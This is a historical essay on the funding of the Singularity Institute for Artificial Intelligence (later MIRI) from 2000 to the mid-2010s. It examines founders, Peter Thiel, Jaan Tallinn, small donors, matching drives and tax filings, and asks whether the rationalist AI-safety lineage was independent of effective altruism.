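# Who Funded the Singularity Institute Before Effective Altruism, and Whether It Shows Independence

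## The Singularity Institute, the rationalists and the claim of independence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 and is one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing great harm. For its first twelve years, the Institute relied mainly on donations from people who had made their money in technology, the best known being the investor Peter Thiel. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, took shape only towards the end of that period, between about 2008 and 2012.

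Money from effective altruism reached MIRI later. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten contributors who have each given at least $500,000, including the Thiel Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became the main funder of effective altruist causes. The AI safety work that began with the Institute may be a separate tradition, which effective altruists joined and helped fund after it was established. Or the Institute's work and effective altruism may have shared ideas from early on, and the later money only made that connection visible.

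### The Institute and its stated purpose

Yudkowsky was twenty in July 2000 and had spent several years writing about how to build a mind smarter than a human one. He had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropy chat list, an email list popular with transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to overcome ageing, the bounds of intelligence and other human limits. This account comes from the Wikipedia article of the time, which a blog copied under the heading *Yudkowsky* (2005). The article gives July 22 as the founding date. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a history that Issa Rice first compiled from tax returns, archived web pages and old mailing lists, gives July 27 and quotes the Institute's own early description in support, so July 27 is the better date. The same description lists Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) as the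 third founder. The Atkinses supplied the first money.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined the "Singularity" in the institute's name as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and set out a route to it. Programmers would write a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design. Each improvement would make the program better at improving itself, until it could decide for itself what to do next. Yudkowsky wanted the project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He described the plan as an account of how to change the future's course, not as a forecast.

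The new Institute took over this aim. The US tax authority granted it charitable status in the spring of 2001, which made donations tax-deductible, and Yudkowsky announced the news on futurist mailing lists and websites. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned mostly with nanotechnology, carried a version on its site. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* states that the long-term purpose of the donations was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman artificial intelligence.

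American charities state their main purpose on their yearly tax return, and Timelines has transcribed the Institute's wording from each period. From 2000 to 2006, the wording was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly", capitalized, to describe an AI whose designers had given it benevolent goals.

In 2007 the Institute rewrote the sentence stating its purpose, which was now to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" (AI able to work across many domains), and also to support new research and foster a community of researchers. Building AI still came first, but the Institute no longer expected to work alone. Its activities fit the new wording fairly well. That year the AI researcher Ben Goertzel became its director of research, and in 2008 an Institute grant helped start OpenCog, the general AI project he led.

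The wording changed again in 2010, the year Goertzel stepped down after the Institute had turned away from OpenCog. The Institute would now develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster research on safe general AI, and "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". The last aim was of a new kind, because it does not mention AI and it states an end (people survive) where the earlier versions had mostly stated a product. The Institute kept this wording through 2012.

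The tax returns probably lag behind what the Institute's staff believed, though, so they are a poor guide to when its thinking changed. Yudkowsky at first assumed that a mind much more intelligent than ours would also be more moral, so the main task was to build one quickly. Timelines dates the end of that assumption to between 2000 and 2003, when he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The purpose stated on the returns stayed the same for at least three more years. The 2005 Wikipedia article describes the Institute as developing a theory of Friendly AI as well as a program, five years before the word "theory" appeared on a return. A donor would have learned more about the Institute's thinking from its essays than from its filings.

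The Institute changed its name at the end of this period as part of a sale. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Singularity Summit, the conference the Institute had run every year since 2006, and the Institute agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on January 30 and gave two further reasons for choosing it. Researchers had told the Institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and a blander one suited its move towards technical research. The announcement said that the mission had not changed. But the wording of the mission on the tax return changed that year to ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", and the Institute would now build such an intelligence only "as necessary". MIRI's *Form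 990* (2025), which covers 2024, still has the first part of that sentence.

### The rationalists and the effective altruists

The rationalist community consists of people who gathered online to study and practise better reasoning. It goes back to SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list on transhumanism, superintelligent AI and threats to human existence. The list's first message dates from February 2000, some months before the Institute existed. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of its contributors, including Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who later wrote papers for the Institute. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his own posts to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could register and write, and the community took its lasting form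 there. LessWrong was about reasoning in general, but the Institute had a practical interest in the subject from early on. In April 2003 Yudkowsky had told SL4 that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The book seems to have become the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that he completed in April 2009. The Institute soon treated LessWrong as a main place to recruit. By 2011 it could tell supporters that the site had over 100,000 visitors a month and local chapters in more than two dozen cities. The Institute's rationality training passed to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, whose name became public in 2012.

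Effective altruism started from a different question, where a given amount of money or working time would do the most good. Its early members compared charities by their results, often in global health, where a cheap treatment can save a life, and many pledged a share of their income to the best charities they could find. Over time, part of the movement came to count preventing human extinction, including extinction through AI, among the best uses of money. The movement got its name from a vote in Oxford in December 2011, but people had already been doing this kind of work for some years, including at GiveWell, which researches charities and publishes recommendations to donors. Some of GiveWell's readers knew of the Institute by June 2010, when a staff member reported in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) several requests for a view on the value of donating to it. The staff member knew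 the subject from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Michael Vassar, the Institute's president.

### Tax returns and matching challenges

Much of what outsiders can learn about the Institute's early money comes from its Form 990s, the yearly returns that US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service and that anyone may read. They show income, spending, assets and officers' pay. Small charities may file a shorter version, the 990-EZ. Under the present rules, summarised in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a charity qualifies for the short form if it has less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets, and one with less than $50,000 in revenue need only confirm that it still exists. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who was deciding whether to donate, examined the Institute's finances in *SIAI*. *SIAI* lists short forms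 for 2002 to 2004 and 2008, and full forms for 2005 to 2007 and 2009.

The return for 2010, for example, lists income of $914,898. Gifts made up $756,002, about 83 per cent, and almost all the rest came from the Institute's programmes, chiefly the Summit. The Institute spent $644,669, including $201,200 on executive pay. ProPublica has extracted figures like these for every year from 2010 onwards. For earlier years there are only copies of the returns, which a reader has to go through by hand.

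A Form 990 mostly reports totals, and the public copy usually leaves out donors' names (the Institute's return for 2009 is a partial exception). The returns can show that the Institute lived on gifts and how much those gifts totaled, but the names have to come from its lists of contributors and its fundraising announcements. None of these sources gives the donors' reasons for giving.

Several of those announcements concern matching challenges, in which one or more large donors promise to equal whatever other people give, up to a limit and before a deadline. For example, Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match every dollar the Institute received from December 21, 2010 to January 20, 2011, up to $125,000. Thiel had backed an earlier matching challenge, with a limit of $100,000, in the winter of 2005–2006.

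The headline figure for a matching drive may be the limit of the match or the whole sum raised, which can be twice as much, so it is easy to count the same money twice. A match also does not prove that the large donor's gift depended on the small ones. Someone who offers to match $100,000 may have meant to give $100,000 anyway, and may be using the offer to draw in other donors. A successful drive is therefore better evidence that the Institute had smaller supporters than that the large donor's gift depended on them.

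### The claim

The claim of independence is based on chronology. The Institute opened in 2000, and people gave it money for years before anyone was called an effective altruist. Something cannot owe its existence to what comes later, so on this argument the rationalist lineage, meaning the AI safety organisations that grew out of the Institute and the rationalist community, does not depend on effective altruism.

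The argument starts from dates, because the Institute and its donors came before effective altruism, but its conclusion is about dependence. Two people who agree on every date may still disagree about that conclusion, because calling one movement independent of another could mean at least four different things.

- *Independent in origin*: the Institute and the rationalist community would have come into being even if effective altruism never had.
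- *Independent in money*: the lineage could pay for its work without donors who gave because of effective altruism.
- *Independent in ideas*: its reasons for working on AI, and its arguments for why people should fund that work, neither came from effective altruism nor shared a common source with it.
- *Independent in people and organisations*: its staff, donors, boards and meeting places were largely separate from those of effective altruism.

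An organisation can be independent in one of these senses and not in another. A charity might owe nothing to a movement for its founding and later draw half its budget from it, or take none of the movement's money while making the same case to the same readers. Independence in money, ideas or people, unlike independence in founding, can also change with time, so a claim about it needs a date. For example, an organisation that was financially independent in 2005 may not have been in 2020.

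## Who gave money to the Institute, 2000 to 2012

### The founders' money

The Institute's first donor was Brian Atkins, one of its founders. He had started Hypermart.net, a company that helped small businesses get onto the web, and sold it in the late 1990s. By June 2000 he was investing the proceeds and giving some of them away. Atkins (2000), in *Re: Are you an extropian?*, told a futurist mailing list that he had given $10,000 each to the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, and the Foresight Institute. He said he was also supporting Yudkowsky's AI research "indefinitely" and hoped to give more to such causes as his investments grew. Atkins was a technology donor, meaning someone whose money came from founding, running or investing in technology companies, and he already supported transhumanist causes.

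He and Sabine Atkins mostly funded Yudkowsky, giving him a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and letting him live rent-free on property they owned. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that a new funder would have to pay about $32,000 a year to leave him as well off. If the fellowship ran at the same rate from June 2000 until the Atkinses stopped paying in the autumn of 2002, it cost them a little under $60,000 in cash.

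The Atkinses were funding an attempt to build an AI. According to Timelines, the Institute began work in July 2001 on Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and cancelled it in 2003. Yudkowsky also worked on the theory of Friendly AI, but in 2002 he described this as a first step, to be developed "in advance". The Atkinses were paying for safety research only in the sense that the Institute wanted the AI it built to be safe.

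Few records survive of why they gave, but people around them did discuss giving in terms of lives saved. In a mailing-list thread that Atkins joined in October 2000, one writer estimated that if the Extropy Institute brought the Singularity four days closer, a gift to it would save the equivalent of six lives for ten dollars. The writer doubted that the Red Cross could match that. Another replied that reaching the Singularity might not be a good thing.

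The Atkinses' support ended in November 2002. Brian Atkins announced that personal financial problems had forced the decision, that their view of the Institute had not changed, and that both would stay on its board. An earlier major donor, whom Yudkowsky did not name, paid for four more months of the fellowship. After that, Yudkowsky expected to live on his savings and, if no money came, to look for a job, which he said he would consider a failure.

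In his appeal for a new sponsor, he described fairly precisely the sort of donor he thought he could get. Most big foundations, he wrote, had narrow interests and slow funding cycles, and their committees were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". A small foundation would be better if one or two founders controlled it and could decide quickly, and an individual was the most likely source of all. The large donors who came later fit this description well. The description also suggests one reason why several of them came from technology, where a person could become rich while young and answer to nobody about how to spend the money.

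### Small gifts, 2002 to 2005

The Institute invited the public to donate from April 2001, when it gained charitable status, but for several years the public gave very little. Its returns for 2002 to 2004 show that it paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research, and it ended 2004 with about $32,000.

In the spring 2004 bulletin *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director in March, thanked the donors of March and April by name and listed the amounts they gave. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Two people gave $200 each, and five others gave monthly, three of them $10 a month. Counting two payments from each monthly donor, the donations total $9,160. Evans gave about three quarters of this, so the Institute depended on a single large donor even when its donations were small.

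The same bulletin announced a matching drive to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary". The Institute wanted to raise $20,000 in 90 days, with $10,000 from major donors matching $10,000 from everyone else. Jason Joachim, who was already giving $150 a month, made the first pledge, of $2,000. According to a 2011 copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute*, the drive ran from July to October 2004 and raised $35,000. This was well above the target and would have covered the Atkinses' old fellowship for almost a year and a half. The article does not separate the matching money from the rest, so small donors may have given only half of the total.

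These donors were also paying for the development of an AI. Emerson described an upcoming software project to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, and wrote that the Institute was close enough to begin assembling the project's team, which so far had two members. By then, the Institute had adopted a policy of not starting the project until it had proved that the result would be good for humanity, so Yudkowsky's theoretical work had priority for funding.

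In February 2005 the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Its 2006 return shows that it began that year with $95,105, but its 2005 return implied $165,284. Reinhart compared the two returns in *SIAI*, found that the gap roughly equalled the programme spending reported elsewhere on the 2005 form, and concluded that the Institute had left out much of this spending when calculating its balance. No money was missing, but the 2005 return alone makes the Institute look much richer than it was.

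### Income and spending from 2006

Gifts rose sharply in 2006, when Thiel's first matching challenge ended, and stayed high. Reinhart found that the Institute took in more than it spent in every year he examined except 2008. He thought the 2008 deficit came from spending money left over from 2007, which seems plausible given the size of that year's gifts.

The best figure for 2009 is $631,794 in gross receipts, meaning everything the Institute took in before deducting costs. It comes from an email that Amy Willey, the Institute's chief operating officer, sent to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell after he interviewed its staff in February 2011. ProPublica has more detail on the later years.

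| Year | Income | Gifts | Programmes, chiefly the Summit | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 | $270,229 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 | −$9,388 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 | $319,847 |

Spending doubled in two years, while gifts rose by about a third. Gifts fell by 12 per cent in 2011, and total income rose that year only because the Summit brought in more. Income for 2012 includes $332,324 from selling assets. The Institute sold the Summit in December of that year, so this may be part of the sale price.

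The tax returns are more reliable here than the staff's estimates. The staff told Karnofsky that the Institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. The return for 2010, which covers nearly the same twelve months, shows about $145,000 more in spending and income about $215,000 above the top of their range. Karnofsky and the staff had agreed to publish the numbers as rough estimates.

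Salaries made up about a third of spending in each of these three years. In early 2011 the Institute had four full-time employees earning between about $36,000 and $80,000, with Yudkowsky the best paid. It also spent about $15,000 a month housing and feeding young researchers in a fellows programme. The staff told Karnofsky that the programme had brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost. If so, some of the Institute's donors had probably first come as fellows, or knew someone who had.

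In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that a contractor had been stealing from the Institute. The Institute's return for 2009 put the loss at $118,803, almost a fifth of the year's gross receipts. Timelines records that the Institute won court judgments in 2012 against two former employees for the full amount, but by July it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

Readers who asked about the theft learned that donors held a majority of the board's seats by 2011. A commenter who knew the Institute's procedures explained under *SIAI* that board members could now watch the bank accounts online and that they reviewed transactions every month. The commenter added that most of the board had changed and that it now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. At least one early donor, Evans, served for a long time. He gave $7,000 in the spring of 2004, was chairman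 of the board in 2014, and was still a member in 2024.

### What the Summit cost and earned

Apart from gifts, the Singularity Summit was the Institute's only substantial source of regular income. The first Summit, at Stanford in May 2006, drew about 1,300 people, according to Wikipedia. Thiel, two Stanford groups and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website co-sponsored it. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, a large sum for an organisation of that size, and the Institute spread the cost over several parts of its tax return.

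By Reinhart's account, the Institute began charging for Summit registration and accepting sponsors in 2008. Costs kept rising each year, but so did the new income. The Summit was roughly breaking even by 2009 and made its first surplus in 2010, when more than 600 people came to San Francisco to hear 22 speakers. A few months later, the staff told Karnofsky that the Summit was slightly profitable. A ticket for the 2011 Summit in New York cost $385 for anyone who paid by the end of July.

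Programme income of $282,134 made up 30 per cent of the Institute's income in 2011, but the Summit probably used up most of it and left little for research. Reinhart asked the Institute to itemise the Summit's costs, and without that breakdown it is impossible to tell how much the Summit contributed after costs in any year. Its main financial value may have been indirect. Every year it brought the Institute's staff together with several hundred people who cared about the subject and could afford to attend, and Reinhart thought it helped later fundraising.

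### Reinhart's study of the donors

Reinhart began his study in the spring of 2011 because he had pledged on LessWrong to give enough to send one person to a rationality camp the Institute was planning, and he wondered whether he should give more. He had no connection with the Institute and had never donated to it. He downloaded its returns for 2002 to 2009, copied the figures into a spreadsheet, and found the 2005 discrepancy by checking whether each year's closing balance matched the next year's opening balance.

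Reinhart then posted a draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), and asked readers to correct it, which made the final version more trustworthy. The draft reported that Yudkowsky had received an additional $83,934 in 2009 for finishing the Sequences. One reader called this the worst thing they had ever learned about the Institute. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his standard salary, and Reinhart realised that he had counted some of the money twice.

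He had to combine several sources to identify donors. The return for 2009 itemised large gifts from several earlier years, the Institute's website listed donors for 2010, and the Institute told him about a 2006 gift from Thiel. He left out known gifts below $5,000.

In 2007, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These three gifts totaled $323,000, most of what the Institute received from donors that year. Zahra is much less well known than Thiel but gave almost as much. Thiel was therefore not the Institute's only major donor in 2007, although losing any one of the three would have hurt it badly.

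A few large donors supplied most of the Institute's money. Reinhart admitted that he had been quite wrong to assume it lived on many small donations from "futurism enthusiasts and small scale rationalists". He expected the return for 2010 to show a wider base, because the staff had told him that more people were giving, but he thought the Institute would still need its large donors. He also warned that its reserves would not last a year if donations stopped. He still decided to give more than he had pledged.

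His finding is solid for the late 2000s, because a few gifts of this size would outweigh a very large number of small ones. It is less informative about how many people gave. Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director, had compiled a longer list from thousands of PayPal records, but even that started at $1,000. The records mixed donations with payments for Summit tickets, and he had to separate them by eye. He also invited donors who wanted to be on the list to write to him, so it may well omit some who had given enough to qualify.

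US tax law limits how far a public charity can rely on a few large donors, so the Institute had reason to want more small ones. Matching challenges were an obvious way to attract them.

### Tallinn, Evans and the challenge of December 2010

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer from Estonia, was still a fairly new donor when he agreed to back such a challenge. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, had found nobody, and was now a donor. The staff were trying to show that impressive people endorsed them, so they had an interest in telling the story this way.

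Tallinn's own explanation is compatible with it, though. The Institute printed his explanation in an appeal that Kaj Sotala, a former visiting fellow, reposted on LessWrong as *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). Tallinn wrote that humans dominated the planet because they were the most intelligent species, that they would lose that position to machines within the century, and that there would be only one chance to get the transition right. He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he had decided to follow the Institute "across 10 time zones".

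Tallinn's explanation of his giving is one of the few direct statements of motive from any large donor of the period. He gave because he thought the problem was enormous and could find hardly anyone else working on it. His money from Skype allowed him to give, but it had little to do with why he chose the Institute.

Evans, by then chief executive of Quinly, a start-up that made mobile applications, shared the match with him. The Institute called Evans a long-time donor. Together the men promised up to $125,000. The announcement did not list their shares separately, so it is not possible to tell how much either of them gave.

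The comments under Sotala's post are unusually good evidence about the small donors, because many readers reported what they had just given. One gave $2,700, the entire balance of their bank account, though they had other savings. Another wrote a cheque for $13,200. A reader in India gave $500 and said it felt like a lot in rupees. A self-described poor college student gave $100, and one person gave £10, hoping that a small gift now would make them more likely to give a larger one later. About twenty people reported a total of at least $25,000, a fifth of the limit, and roughly half of that came from the $13,200 cheque.

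One of them also compared these reports with the Institute's own progress bar, which stood at $8,500. This reader estimated that the gifts mentioned in the comments came to about $6,700. If both figures are right, LessWrong readers who commented on that one page had given nearly four fifths of the money in the early days of the drive. Their share may have fallen later as other supporters heard of the drive. But the early share suggests that the small-scale rationalists Reinhart had imagined existed, even though the Institute did not depend on their gifts to keep going.

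### The summer challenge of 2011

The next matching challenge had the same limit. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) promised to match every donation until August 31, for a possible total of $250,000 to fund research and the coming Summit. The Institute named nineteen backers this time, instead of two large donors: seventeen individuals or couples, a company and a donor using a pseudonym.

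The list is useful for testing how well the term "technology donor" describes the Institute's funders. The announcement gave only names, so the evidence about each person has to come from other sources. Here, a technology donor is a backer who founded or ran a technology company, and a rationalist reader is one who took part in the community around LessWrong.

| Group | Backers |
|---|---|
| Technology founders and executives | Luke Nosek, Edwin Evans |
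| Rationalist readers | Zvi Mowshowitz, John Salvatier, Louie Helm, "Clippy" |
| Both | Quixey |
| Not enough evidence to place | Rob Zahra, Brian Cartmell, Rick Schwall, Mike Blume, Jeff Bone, Johan Edström, Kevin Fischer, Emil Gilliam, Rob and Oksana Brazell, Guy Srinivasan, John Chisholm, John Ku |

Nosek had co-founded PayPal with Thiel and others, and Evans ran Quinly. Mowshowitz was one of the leaders of the New York LessWrong group, and Salvatier had advised Reinhart on how to continue his study. Helm worked for the Institute and organised fundraising among LessWrong readers, so he was helping to match donations to his own employer. "Clippy" was a LessWrong user who posted in character as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example of a goal that sounds harmless but is dangerous. Quixey, a start-up building a search engine for apps, belongs in both groups because one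 of its founders, Liron Shapira, was active on LessWrong.

On this evidence, "technology donor" fits three of the nineteen and "rationalist reader" fits five. Information about the other twelve could easily change the balance, and some of them probably worked in technology. Zahra and Cartmell complicate both labels because they made their large gifts in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. Evans had started giving even earlier. LessWrong therefore did not first bring these three to the Institute, whatever they thought of the site by 2011.

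The backers also did not need to be rich. Divided equally, $125,000 comes to about $6,600 for each name on the list, which a well-paid professional could afford, and the reader who sent $13,200 the previous winter had given twice that. A commenter on the summer challenge, apparently the same person who had emptied a bank account in December, emptied one again to give $5,100 and mentioned having donated 26 per cent of their gross income the year before. An intern gave £300, a tenth of a summer's pay. Another reader gave about $1,000, which Google, presumably their employer, matched. Such money may have come from the technology industry, but it came out of wages, and calling these people technology donors would misleadingly group them with Thiel and Tallinn.

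The term fits the Atkinses, Thiel and Tallinn well, but it fits the many people giving by 2011 much less well. Those many donors had not made the Institute financially secure. Its next drive, at the end of that year, had a goal of $100,000, and the appeal on LessWrong was titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. The Institute was planning to apply for grants and to advertise a credit card that would earn it money.

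The nineteen names come without amounts or reasons for giving. One backer may have given $50,000 and another $500. A PayPal founder or a LessWrong reader might have given because they wanted the Singularity to arrive, because they feared it, or because a friend asked them. Reinhart had no figures for 2000 or 2001, when the Atkinses' money mattered most, and it is still unknown what the Atkinses gave beyond Yudkowsky's fellowship and housing.

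## Peter Thiel's support and why it ended

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002, and then started a hedge fund and made the first outside investment in Facebook. Unlike most of the Institute's other donors, he publicly explained his gifts while he was making them. Years after he stopped, he explained them rather differently.

### How Thiel came to the Institute

Timelines credits Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, with winning Thiel's support, and lists no gift from Thiel before December 2005. The Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area between those dates, which probably helped because Thiel had a home in San Francisco. The date of Thiel's first meeting with Yudkowsky is less clear than the date of his first gift.

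The Institute's supporters there belonged to a fairly small circle. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a 2007 post on a life-extension blog, described the Institute as a friendly competitor of the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that funds research on reversing ageing. The two shared major donors and volunteers. Thiel gave to both, but his giving to anti-ageing research probably did not lead him to AI. He pledged $3.5 million to Methuselah in September 2006, nine months after he first backed the Institute.

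### What he gave

Thiel's first matching challenge ran from December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006. Other donors gave enough to reach the limit, so he gave the full $100,000, about three times what the Institute held at the end of 2004.

The size of his 2007 gift is less clear. The tax return that Reinhart used in *SIAI* shows only $125,000 from Thiel for that year, but two reports on the $400,000 challenge that the Institute announced in May could suggest that he gave the full amount. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) called the challenge "backed by" Thiel, and Fight Aging! said that he was funding it.

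The Institute thanked several "matching fund donors" in its announcement, so Thiel was not the only backer. It also quoted one backer, not named in Fight Aging!'s excerpt, who had pledged $200,000 and would add $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days. This was probably Thiel, because he is usually said to have put up half of the $400,000.

If Thiel paid in proportion to what came in, $125,000 out of $200,000 means that the drive reached $250,000, five eighths of its goal. Supporters later remembered it falling short, and one gave a similar figure of about $270,000. Thiel therefore probably promised $200,000 and paid less because other people gave less than the Institute had hoped. He may also have paid some of the money in 2008.

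One supporter guessed that the disappointing result led Thiel to give less afterwards. If it did, the reduction was temporary. In February 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. That was twice his 2007 gift and between 36 and 50 per cent of that total.

Those figures were rough, so the table also sets the $250,000 against the 2010 tax return.

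| Compared with | Amount | Thiel's $250,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, staff's low estimate | $500,000 | 50% |
| Money raised, staff's high estimate | $700,000 | 36% |
| Gifts, 2010 tax return | $756,002 | 33% |
| All income, 2010 tax return | $914,898 | 27% |
| Spending, 2010 tax return | $644,669 | 39% |

The best single figure for Thiel's share is probably a third of gifts, which is still a lot to get from one person. His gift would have covered the salaries of the four full-time employees whose pay the staff listed for Karnofsky, which totaled about $226,000.

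The Institute could nevertheless have survived 2010 without Thiel. It ended the year with a surplus of $270,229, which would have been about $20,000 without his $250,000. A second year without him would have been much harder, because in 2011 the Institute spent slightly more than it took in. If Thiel gave a similar amount that year, losing it would have left a deficit of about $260,000, nearly as much as the entire 2010 surplus. The Institute would then have had to cut staff or find another donor who would give as much.

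Tax rules that limit how much a charity can rely on large donors also prevented Thiel from funding the Institute alone. Anything one person gives beyond 2 per cent of a charity's total support over four years does not count as public support. A public charity has to get at least 10 per cent of its support from the public, and preferably a third. In 2011 the Institute warned its supporters that it was running short of public support.

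MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation, Thiel's private charity, with $1,627,000. The three gifts described above add up to only $475,000, so most of his money must have come in other years. The total averages about $163,000 a year from 2005 to 2015. It may overstate what he gave himself, because MIRI's totals for recent contributors include matching money that their gifts attracted, and its totals for past contributors may do the same. Jaan Tallinn's total is almost the same as Thiel's, at $1,631,447. Open Philanthropy, which came later, has given nearly ten times as much as either.

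### His name and his contacts

Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisers on February 13, 2006, six days before his first challenge closed. Three months later he co-sponsored the first Singularity Summit. The second Summit, in September 2007, opened with a party at his San Francisco house, attended by about a hundred people from the technology world. Thiel was the kind of donor Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2002, and he could also introduce the Institute's staff to others like him.

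The staff also used Thiel's name. When Karnofsky objected in 2011 that impressive people spoke at the Summit but seldom endorsed the Institute's work, they named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest endorsers. Karnofsky replied that he had already known about Thiel, but that talking to Tallinn, who was new to him, might change his mind. By then Thiel's endorsement seems to have mattered less to a sceptical outsider than to a journalist.

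Thiel's largest effort to find the Institute other donors came in late 2010. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reported that he had invited a couple of hundred wealthy friends to a San Francisco auditorium, where eight organisations made their case for about five minutes each. Besides the Institute, they included the SENS Foundation, which works on reversing ageing, the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build independent cities at sea, and the X Prize Foundation. Thiel's foundation promised to match whatever the guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. If 200 guests had each given the Institute $1,000, it would have received $400,000 including the match. It is unclear how much the Institute received, or whether the staff's figure of $250,000 included any of it.

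Thiel also invested in companies that were trying to build AI. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong post introducing and transcribing one of his interviews, calls him a major investor in DeepMind, the London AI company, and a founding investor in OpenAI. These investments matter for his motives because he was paying for work on building AI as well as work on making it safe. They do not establish that he met the founders of either company through the Institute.

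### His reasons at the time

Thiel explained his giving most fully in *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, between sessions of the 2007 Summit. He said he supported the Institute because its people were really smart and were working on an important problem. More generally, he wanted to support worthwhile causes that no market would pay for, because their benefits might be spread across all of humanity or might lie 20 to 40 years away, too far off for a company to profit from. He said governments and universities would avoid such work if it was unconventional or fitted no political agenda. He thought causes like this were "systematically underfunded" and named the Institute as a great example and life extension as another.

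Thiel was not sure that the Singularity would happen. He declined to put a probability on it, and said that AI might take centuries if computer chips stopped improving. But he argued that nobody in the early twentieth century could have calculated the odds of a communist revolution either, and that people would have been right to worry about one. He was funding work on a possibility he thought others had failed to imagine. He was also wary of the word "transhumanist" because he felt it suggested running away from being human.

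Thiel had no such doubts about the speed of progress. Bill Joy, formerly chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued that people should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous to develop. Thiel called this "not even wrong". If virtuous people gave up these technologies, he said, evil people would develop them, and only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard", because he expected them to develop the technology more benignly than their rivals.

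In 2007 Thiel cared about safety in the sense that he wanted the course of technology to be "positive rather than negative", but he thought speed would help achieve this. Similarly, a short biography of him on Cato Unbound, a libertarian website, lists the Institute among the causes he supported and says that it "promotes the development of artificial intelligence", but doesn't mention risk. Tallinn gave mainly because he feared that humanity would get only one chance at the transition, whereas Thiel, in his interview with Bailey, seems to have been more afraid of stagnation and of governments.

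Parts of his reasoning resemble effective altruism. Effective altruists usually judge a cause by the size of the problem, how little money it already gets and how much good extra money would do. Thiel's rule covers the first two. He also thought it worth paying for work that might not help anyone for 100 or 200 years, and many effective altruists would agree.

Nothing Thiel said meets the third test. He never estimated how much the Institute could achieve with another dollar, or compared it with other charities and gave to the best. His pledge to Methuselah was 35 times the limit of his first match for the Institute. At the 2010 event he offered all eight organisations identical terms, whereas someone trying to do the most good per dollar would have wanted to rank them. He praised them there for working on "intensive" technology, meaning technology that makes something dramatically better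 instead of copying what already works, and said such work would naturally look weird. This is much closer to the thinking of a venture investor, who backs several long shots in the hope that one succeeds.

The resemblance could also have arisen without any contact between the two. Economists have long argued that markets underpay for things that benefit everybody, and a libertarian investor could easily have applied that argument to charity on his own. Thiel's 2007 interview is good evidence that a donor could come to support the Institute through this kind of reasoning, but weak evidence about donors who left no such statement.

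### The end of his support

Timelines dates the end of Thiel's role as an important funder to 2015. MIRI now lists his foundation under past contributors, which means it has given less than $500 in the last five years. Neither side seems to have publicly explained at the time why his support ended.

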